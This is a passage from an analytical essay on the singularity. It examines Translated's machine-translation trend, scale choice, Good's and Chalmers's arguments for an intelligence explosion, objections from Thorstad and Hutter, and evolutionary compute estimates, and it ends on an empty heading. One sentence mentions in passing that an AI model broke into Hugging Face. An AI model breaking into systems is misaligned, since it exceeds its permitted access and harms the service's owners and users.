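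The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 in 2022, against about 1 for checking a good human translation, according to the news site Futurism. Translated found the decline "surprisingly linear" and defined the singularity as the point where the two times meet. The extrapolation takes two lines:

$$\frac{3.5 - 2.0}{7} \approx 0.21 \text{ seconds a year} \qquad\qquad \frac{2.0 - 1.0}{0.21} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}$$

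If the count starts at the end of 2022, the machine would catch up in the second half of 2027. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) rounded this to "around five years", MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gave about six, and Futurism gave seven. The published figures are rounded too, and an error of a tenth of a second at each end could move the date by more than two years. If the true values were 3.6 and 1.9 seconds, the line would reach one second in September 2026, and if they were 3.4 and 2.1, it would take until the end of 2028.

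The shape of the curve matters even more. The line can't stay straight forever, because it would reach zero seconds in 2032 and then go negative. A rival language company objects in Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* that each further improvement costs more than the last, so the curve should flatten and might never reach parity. In its own experiment, a model with 4.7 billion parameters, against 7.6 million for the older one, raised an automatic quality score only from 0.49 to 0.60. One comparison on one such score can't establish the shape of a different curve, but the objection is reasonable. Suppose that the gap between the machine and the one-second mark shrinks by the same proportion each year. It fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 in seven years, or about 12 per cent a year. That curve fits the two published figures as well as the straight line does:

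| End of year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Gap shrinks by 12 per cent a year (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2032 | −0.1 | 1.3 |

Translated saw a straight line rather than a curve in its yearly data up to 2022, which is some evidence for its version. The line and the curve would be far enough apart by now to distinguish, so a current figure from the same data would be very useful. In March 2026, however, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) still gave the old figure of about two seconds as current. *The translation singularity* (2026), a competitor's article, reports that Translated also aimed to match the top 1 per cent of translators by 2025, and that the deadline has passed. A competitor's account of a missed target needs checking, but Translated could answer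 it by publishing its later measurements.

### What the data rules leave out

Translated based the trend only on completed, high-quality jobs in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which have plenty of text to train on and a record of good machine translation. It excluded large customers' jobs, where specially adapted systems made editing much faster than average. It also excluded sentences that needed no edits and those that took more than ten seconds per word, since the translator might have taken a break.

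That last rule is odd for a claim about approaching perfection. Suppose a machine translates 100 sentences of equal length. At first it gets 20 right, which take one second per word to check, and the other 80 take three seconds per word to correct. Later it gets 60 right, and the remaining 40 are as hard to correct as before. The average over all sentences falls from 2.6 seconds to 1.8, but Time to Edit, as Translated calculated it for the trend, stays at 3 because it counts only edited sentences. *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, from Phrase, another translation-software company, describes the same problem. Phrase includes untouched segments, and in its example the average then falls from 4.8 seconds to 3.6.

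Counting only edited sentences may make machine translation look worse than it is. It also means that the falling line shows corrections getting quicker, not rarer. Translated's one-second target is the time for checking a colleague's translation "which doesn't require any editing", so the forecast compares sentences that needed correction with sentences that didn't. A perfect machine would leave no edited sentences to average, and the measure would become undefined at the point where the singularity was supposed to arrive.

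The ten-second limit, by contrast, probably makes machines look closer to people than they are. Translated removed sentences that exceeded it because they suggested interruptions or "unusually high complexity", and machines are most likely to fall short of people on complex sentences. If machine translation had more such failures in 2015 than in 2022, the limit also hides some of the progress. The company chose its rules mostly for a practical reason, to compare one year with another. The rules make the trend more credible as a description of ordinary work in six languages, but less suitable for deciding when machines have caught up with people.

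The remaining gap looks larger by a second measure from the same company, the number of errors. In 2022, raw machine translation had around 50 errors per thousand words, compared with around 10 after a top translator had reviewed the text. That is about five times as many errors, while machine translation took only about twice as long to edit as human translation.

Translated also has a commercial interest in the answer. In its announcement, Translated (2022) forecast that the singularity in translation would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least a hundred times as much demand for machine translation. It sells both services, and has since promoted Time to Edit to customers as a "new standard" in *AI-Powered Translation Automation*. This interest does not make the data wrong, and few other organisations could have collected it. The forecast also helps to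 show what the company means by "singularity", because a firm that expected machines to outthink everyone within a few years would be unlikely to plan for ten times as much work for human translators or to promise, as Translated did, that "Machines won't ever replace humans."

### From translation to self-improvement

Because of the word "singularity", Translated's graph can be used to support three claims at once: that machines will translate as well as professionals, that a machine which does so has general intelligence, and that AI will then improve itself. Most readers of the headlines would have understood the word to mean the third.

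Time to Edit is directly relevant only to the first. Even there, Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, was more careful in speaking to TNW than the headlines were. He expected parity within the decade for the ten biggest languages, in texts of average complexity. He thought it had already happened in a few languages and some specialised fields, and might never happen in rare languages. By his account, if parity in translation were the singularity, it had already arrived in those few languages and fields by January 2023, yet nothing about them became unpredictable.

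The argument for the second claim is that translation requires an accurate model of reality. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A French translator has to know whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, because the two nouns have different genders. The English grammar doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know how packing works. Work on translation has also led to new methods. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation in 2017, a year before OpenAI used it in its first GPT system. But a person or a machine can translate every pronoun correctly without being able to plan a budget or run an experiment.

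The company's own explanation of its straight line counts against the third claim. The company suggests that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that progress stayed steady because resources also grew exponentially. Computing power doubled every two years, the volume of translated text grew by 6.2 per cent a year, and training methods became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019. On this account, returns were diminishing, and growing inputs from outside had to make up for it. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress would have to speed up without such help.

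Kurzweil took all three steps in 2002. He wrote that once a computer reaches human level "it will necessarily soar past it", because circuits are millions of times faster than nerve cells and machines can share what they learn instantly. These are good reasons to expect a machine with human abilities to be more useful than a person, but they don't show that it could improve its own design, or how quickly.

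Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) would reject the second step of the argument, because they see "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, they argue that a person learns continuously by acting in the world and has goals that come from needing to eat, sleep and belong. A language model has no body or needs, but has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. They also warn of "anthropomorphic seduction", in which we assume that systems that talk like us have minds. This is a particular problem for any measure based on language.

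Others have made the objection more generally. On his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly criticises people who picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that somebody could keep turning up. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one number would be arbitrary. Sprinting and high jumping are different skills, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so it makes sense to call someone physically fit. Human mental abilities also tend to go together, but a machine's need not, so an exam score may be a much better guide to a person's other abilities than to a model's.

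Even so, a system that handles language and code well can take part in most intellectual work, whether or not it understands anything as people do, because lawyers, programmers, mathematicians and scientists do much of their work by reading and writing. This work includes AI research. To speed that research up, a system has to be good at the tasks involved, but it can still be very bad at things any child can do. The ladder objection therefore shows that passing a language test doesn't prove human-level intelligence, but it leaves open whether AI can accelerate its own development.

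Riemer and Peter's separate argument against self-improvement is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start. This rules out a program that rewrites itself during a conversation, but not recursive self-improvement in the wider sense, where AI systems help people build the next system. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them.

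### The same progress on different scales

Suppose that everyone agreed on which AI systems were more capable than which others. They would still have to decide how much more capable, and the shape of the curve depends on their answer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper mainly about how long each round of self-improvement takes, explains the problem with chess. Researchers rate chess programs by Elo scores, and a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player, leaving draws aside. An Elo score is thus a logarithm of playing strength. If a program gains 100 points a year against an opponent that never improves, its progress looks like this:

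| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off. All three describe the same games, so someone could use the same results to claim steady progress, an explosion or a plateau. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is natural for AI in general, or even that one exists.

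Steady improvement can produce an infinity on some scales. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails once every ten tasks on average. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a year, the number of tasks per failure reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the system stops making mistakes. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. In the mathematics of black holes, the infinity at the event horizon is of this kind, but no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre. Ord adds that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures.

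Translated's line also contains a singularity of this kind. In words per minute, the same data show editors working at 17 in 2015 and 30 in 2022. If the seconds per word keep falling along the same line, the editors reach 60 words a minute in 2027 and infinity in 2032. Progress looks explosive on this scale, although the seconds per word fall as steadily as before. The infinite speed is not believable, because a translator has to read the words.

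Changing the scale changes some conclusions about growth but not others. Ord calls two measures similar if each must grow without limit whenever the other does. Elo scores and odds are similar, so if one became infinite at some date, the other would too, but growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and not on the other. Accuracy isn't similar to tasks per failure, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. A bend in a capability curve is therefore weak evidence of an explosion until someone explains why that scale is the right one. This is easier to explain when the scale measures something that matters for other reasons, such as the cost of a finished translation or the months of work needed to build the next model.

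## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

An upward bend in a capability curve proves little until someone explains why machines should improve faster once they do the designing. Good gave his explanation in three sentences of a paper that runs to more than fifty pages. As numbered steps, it looks like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
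2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine.

In his abstract, Good introduced step 3 with "therefore", and the inference nearly holds. A machine that beats everyone at design can design a better machine than anyone else could. If one person designed the machine itself, it can also improve on its own design. But no single person designs a modern AI system, and a machine could be a better designer than anyone at a company without being better than the whole company. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids this gap in the argument by setting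 a higher bar for superintelligence. It requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

Step 4 doesn't follow in the same way, because the definition guarantees only the first improvement. For the improvement to continue, the second machine has to be a better designer than the machine that designed it, not just better than people. An explosion also requires the gains to add up to something large, and to do so quickly. Good's "unquestionably" covers all of this, though he may not have meant to claim so much. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reads him as mainly concerned with how the explosion begins, and less with how far or how fast it goes. Decades later, Sandberg still found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", in a passage that *Intelligence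 Explosion Microeconomics* quotes.

A teacher in a Berkeley audience once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers saw several ways this might fail. We may not know how to train the first superteacher, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains have limits. Good's argument has the same form, so whether it works depends on facts about machines.

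### Three levels and a proviso

In 2010, Chalmers divided Good's leap into stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
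2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, or slightly longer.

Each line of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI+, or a machine's lack of motivation to build a successor. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff doubted that the US government would try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

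The proviso could make the argument impossible to refute. Chalmers saw this danger and did not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, but shortages remain ambiguous. If AI research stalls for lack of electricity, a believer can blame a defeater, and a critic can say that the machines never had the ability to improve themselves. Chalmers admits that a resource limit could be classified either way, so anyone who wants to test his argument should decide beforehand which shortages count as defeaters.

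The time limits also matter. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but not nearly enough for AI++.

### Reaching human level and passing it

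Chalmers defends premise 1 partly by appeal to evolution, but mainly by appeal to brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that if the brain is a machine and people can eventually simulate any machine, they can build AI. Some philosophers object that a simulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Other critics worry that AI would lack a body or a culture. He replies that engineers could supply both, and that the premise allows centuries for them to do so.

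Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning, the method AI companies now use, to be extendible.

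So far, they have extended it very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, that companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and that better algorithms make each unit of computation go about three times as far. Together, these give

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11$$

times as much effective computing every year, which they round down to ten.

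These are inputs, however, and the method relies largely on human writing. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and training today's models on text that other models have written can make them worse. Human-level models might generate better data through simulations and practice, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. This is a direct objection to premise 2. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected more broadly that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers could accept that, because premise 2 needs only a small extension past human level, and he expects cleverer systems to find new methods after that.

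Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all run at once:

- Companies keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- Researchers find a fundamentally different kind of algorithm.
- Large groups of AI agents achieve together what no single agent could.
- AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

Only the last of these routes is Good's mechanism. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore come true without an intelligence explosion, for instance if human engineers kept enlarging their models. Superintelligence reached by one of the other routes would not prove Good right. Genewein and colleagues add that recursive improvement has no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. They think it could explode, fade out fairly soon or do anything in between.

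### Without a single measure of intelligence

Chalmers's premises all compare the intelligence of different systems, so denying that intelligence is one quantity challenges every premise. A commentary published by IEET criticized Chalmers for refusing to define AI++, AI+ or even AI in a talk on the argument. His published definitions rank systems against people and mice, but such a ranking still requires a measure of intelligence.

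Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires an ability $G$, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability. It also requires an ability $H$ that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises once $G$ has risen far enough. If $G$ explodes, $H$ therefore rises too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

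Machines' uneven abilities alone would not be a strong objection to this version. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the original, because each ability now needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds an explosion more plausible in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy. Similarly, an AI system might become superb at programming but still be poor at judging what to program.

### Cleverer machines and better designers

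Good's definition includes skill at design, so a machine that was brilliant but bad at engineering wouldn't meet it. Chalmers requires only that AI+ be more intelligent than any person, so he has to show that intelligence brings design ability. He gives the example of Alan Turing, suggesting that a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Turing to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

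Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet far less capable of designing such systems. Restating the example in terms of design ability doesn't help, because Turing's achievements suggest that he was a far better designer than the average person rather than a slightly better one, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything themselves.

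This leaves premise 3 without its best-known example, but Chalmers can still begin with design ability and drop the claim about intelligence. He then needs what he calls the proportionality thesis. Let $G(a)$ be the design ability of system $a$, and let $G'(a)$ be the design ability of the best system that $a$ could create. Whenever $a$ is a better designer than $b$, the thesis requires that

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

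In words, a designer who is 10 per cent better can create a system that is at least 10 per cent better. If people can build a system 10 per cent better than themselves, and every generation repeats the gain, design ability passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, or after 12 if each gain is 50 per cent. The thesis has to hold only for enough generations to produce an increase of this kind.

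The proportionality thesis could fail through diminishing returns, with a gain of 10 per cent followed by 5 and then 2.5. McDermott pointed out that such a series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already stipulates a minimum gain for every generation. He is right, but whether real machines would achieve that minimum is still in dispute. Chalmers knew this was the weak point. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he regretted that none had focused on the thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

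### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad took up that challenge. His main complaint is that the Turing example is local. It samples one moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and an explosion requires the thesis to hold through many generations. He adds five reasons to doubt that it would:

- Claims of sustained, accelerating growth are extraordinary, so they need unusually strong evidence.
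- Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster.
- Materials, energy and the laws of physics set limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
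- Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance.

The second reason is the most important, because it applies to AI itself. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and only a huge increase in people and money kept Moore's law going. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He specifies that he means the results from a fixed amount of research. But AI could also supply far more research, and whether that would outweigh the growing difficulty depends on how fast each increases.

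The fifth reason is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains. But the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo points, and a steady gain in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Thorstad could fairly answer that his opponents must then say which scale they mean, and he in effect makes this point with transistors. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, though the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion.

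Thorstad and Chalmers are also arguing partly about different claims. Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers often too slow for an explosion. Chalmers's argument requires only that AI++ arrive "within decades" of AI+, so twenty years would be fast enough. Thorstad's reasons count heavily against an explosion in days or months. They are weaker against premise 3 as Chalmers wrote it, because they show that he hasn't proved the proportionality thesis but not that it is false.

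### Ceilings and other formal limits

If intelligence has a maximum and people are already near it, premise 3 fails at once. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes this possibility seriously because his own theory contains a maximum. He and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give every agent $\pi$ a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

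Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes ten extra bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The score lies between zero and one. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans the best actions across all of them.

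Hutter explains the ceiling with games. In a world with only tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a perfect player, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game takes far too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. Changing the scale can make the perfect player's finite score infinite, just as the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite at 100 per cent accuracy. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, since the last steps are tiny on the original scale. But he allows that a tiny lead could decide who wins, as in a sprint.

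A ceiling rules out infinite intelligence on the original scale, but it could be just above human level or far above it. Hutter doubts that we are near the ceiling, though he can't rule that out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. I think this is a reasonable guess about biology, and it means the ceiling doesn't refute premise 3 for any explosion that stops at a finite level.

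Hutter also objects that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see outside. People outside would soon be unable to follow events, which might look like random noise. Chalmers expects there would be signs of the explosion, such as processes that had not sped up or new kinds of behaviour from better algorithms. He also points out that a system that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be far beyond us even if it had no better ideas. Speed alone could therefore matter enormously in practice, but this doesn't support premise 3, because Chalmers had stipulated that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence.

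Logic and physics also limit self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy cost of computation, the time that real-world experiments take, and problems that no algorithm can solve. One such problem is determining whether any given program will ever finish, known as the halting problem. So no AI system can have an infallible method for judging every possible rewrite of itself. But a system could test promising rewrites and keep those that work, as human engineers do, at the risk of missing a flaw.

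The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used computability to attack Chalmers's argument more directly. An ordinary computer program can't produce a program that solves problems beyond the reach of all ordinary programs, so he concluded that AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all fall within the ordinary class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

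AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine can equal it. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for linear gains. The original theory also has trouble representing an agent as part of its own environment, which is a serious gap in any account of a machine that modifies itself. Researchers proposed an extension in 2025 to address this. Genewein and colleagues say it is still hard to tell from the known limits which specific abilities a superintelligence could have.

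### Which premises need measurement

Argument alone can settle some of these claims. The others depend on how real systems behave:

| Claim | Kind of question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A machine better than everyone at every intellectual task is also a better designer than any one person | Conceptual | None needed |
| People can build such a machine | Empirical | Results on real research and engineering work |
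| The method that reaches human level extends beyond it | Empirical | Performance beyond the best experts as computing and data grow |
| Better design ability brings other abilities with it | Empirical | Correlations between abilities across many AI systems |
| Better designers create proportionately better designers | Empirical, once people agree on a scale | Gains over several generations with the same resources |
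| There is a maximum of intelligence | Conceptual, given a definition such as Hutter's | Mathematical proof |
| People are far below that maximum | Empirical | Human performance on tasks with known best solutions |

The proportionality thesis would be the most informative to test. Researchers could give two AI systems the same computing power, data, time and human help, and ask each to build a successor. If the thesis holds and the first system is 20 per cent better at designing AI, its successor should be at least 20 per cent better at it than the second system's successor. Repeated shortfalls would count strongly against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the successors kept meeting the threshold, that would support the thesis only for the generations tested, because Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies to any short run of measurements.

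## The argument from evolution and evolutionary computation

Good's argument begins with a machine that designs better than people do, so it needs a separate reason to think that anyone can build one. Evolution may provide that reason. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead ought to manage it too, and much faster. Chalmers offers this, alongside brain emulation, as support for his premise that people will build AI:

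1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A critic could reject step 2 by saying that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex to copy, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. That makes step 2 harder to deny, but a critic who thinks evolution depended on luck can then dispute step 1 instead.

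*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that creating intelligence can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will find some way to do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making this version of the argument when he pointed out that birds, bats and insects flew long before people did. In the other, engineers create intelligence by running evolution itself on a fast enough computer.

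The version about difficulty depends on some confidence in engineers, which evolution can't provide. Anyone who already has enough of that confidence doesn't need evolution as evidence. The version about simulation depends on a claim about computing power, which people can at least try to calculate. Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

### Luck that nobody could notice

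Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ of the planets that have life. Everyone who ever wonders about the odds still lives on one of the lucky planets. This is an observation selection effect: the conditions for making an observation also determine what the observer will see. Whether intelligence evolves easily or hardly ever, all evolved observers find that it evolved on their planet:

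$$\frac{P(\text{observers find that they evolved} \mid \text{easy})}{P(\text{observers find that they evolved} \mid \text{hard})} = \frac{1}{1}$$

Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't favour either. If this is the right way to reason, we can't infer anything from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent of people are after tails, so heads is a hundred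 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the advantage of heads and makes the two equally likely.

The self-sampling assumption gives the ratio of one above. The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports easy evolution, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that its supporters should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution, even if all other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from the mere fact that we exist. Supporters must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as they gave this any chance to begin with. Readers who can't accept that have to look for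 evidence in the biological record.

### Clever octopuses and hard steps

Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors but not necessarily in other lineages, so other animals are useful evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny, wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, without training.

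Biologists call this convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same trait. It suggests that the step from simple nervous systems to complex learning was not very hard. But the octopus's brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to do legal work. The wormlike ancestor might also, by luck, have had traits that made complex learning easier to evolve. Eyes evolved many times, for instance, but all of them use opsins, proteins the common ancestor already had.

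In slides for a talk, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and people, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species is not enough to decide between them, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

Timing provides another clue. Hanson and the physicist Brandon Carter modelled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and may have had about 1.1 billion left, so we arrived about 80 per cent of the way through. Among planets that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so this early is about

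$$0.8^n$$

This is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, 1 per cent for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Intelligence could still have needed a few very unlikely accidents, but probably not hundreds. The model also implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, its results depend on how long Earth would have stayed habitable, and it can miss dead ends, in which an early design spreads everywhere and blocks a better one.

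Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. This seems right, since the evidence from animals such as octopuses and from the timing of evolution rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. The argument still matters for abilities that AI systems lack, though it is no longer needed for those they already have, such as writing software.

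### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons. They take the $10^{19}$ insects alive today, give each as many neurons as a fruit fly ($10^5$), and multiply by ten to cover other animals, which makes $10^{25}$ neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The low end looks like a slip, because their inputs give about $10^{34}$. The best supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$ operations per second, and a century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap.

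In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation as one of several "biological anchors" for forecasting AI. Her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck, according to the research institute Epoch AI. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. She assumed that our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm, and that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed $10^{25}$ operations per second for about a billion years, or roughly $10^{41}$ in all. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lowers this to $1.79 \times 10^{40}$ using a thermodynamic estimate.

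The table converts these estimates to total operations. For Shulman and Bostrom, it combines $10^{25}$ neurons and a billion years with the computing requirements they give for different models of a neuron.

| Assumption | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Revised version of Cotra's anchor | $2 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Cotra's anchor | $10^{41}$ |
| Neurons in highly abstract form, 1 operation per second each | $3 \times 10^{41}$ |
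| Simple neurons, 1,000 operations per second | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Electrically realistic neurons, 1.2 million operations per second | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Neurons in many separate compartments, 12 billion operations per second | $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

The choice of neuron model alone changes the estimate by ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Other assumptions matter as much. Sempere objects that a simulation also needs an environment for the animals to live in, which Cotra's figure leaves out. Including it would raise the estimate. Selecting for intelligence directly would lower it, since much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 would reduce the largest figure to $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations and Cotra's to $10^{16}$, which by her own estimate is what one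 human brain does in ten seconds.

Cotra meant her figure as an upper bound on what AI would need, and according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, she gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent. But the selection effect undermines even the upper bound. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, a reliable simulation would have to cover about a million planets, which adds six orders of magnitude to her figure.

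CeSIA compares Cotra's anchor with PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending imply that the computation used in training runs grows by a factor of about 3.75 a year. At that rate, the largest run would now take about $10^{27}$ operations, 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Closing the gap would take another 24 years and a several-billion-fold increase in spending. If spending stayed constant and only hardware got cheaper, it would take about 80 years.

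So repeating evolution by brute force is no more practical than it was in 2012. Engineers have instead built systems that handle language and code with perhaps a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's anchor, which supports the idea that people can search far more efficiently than nature did. But the comparison overstates the engineers' efficiency, because their models learn from human writing, which exists only because evolution had already produced human brains.

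### An evolutionary algorithm on three parcels

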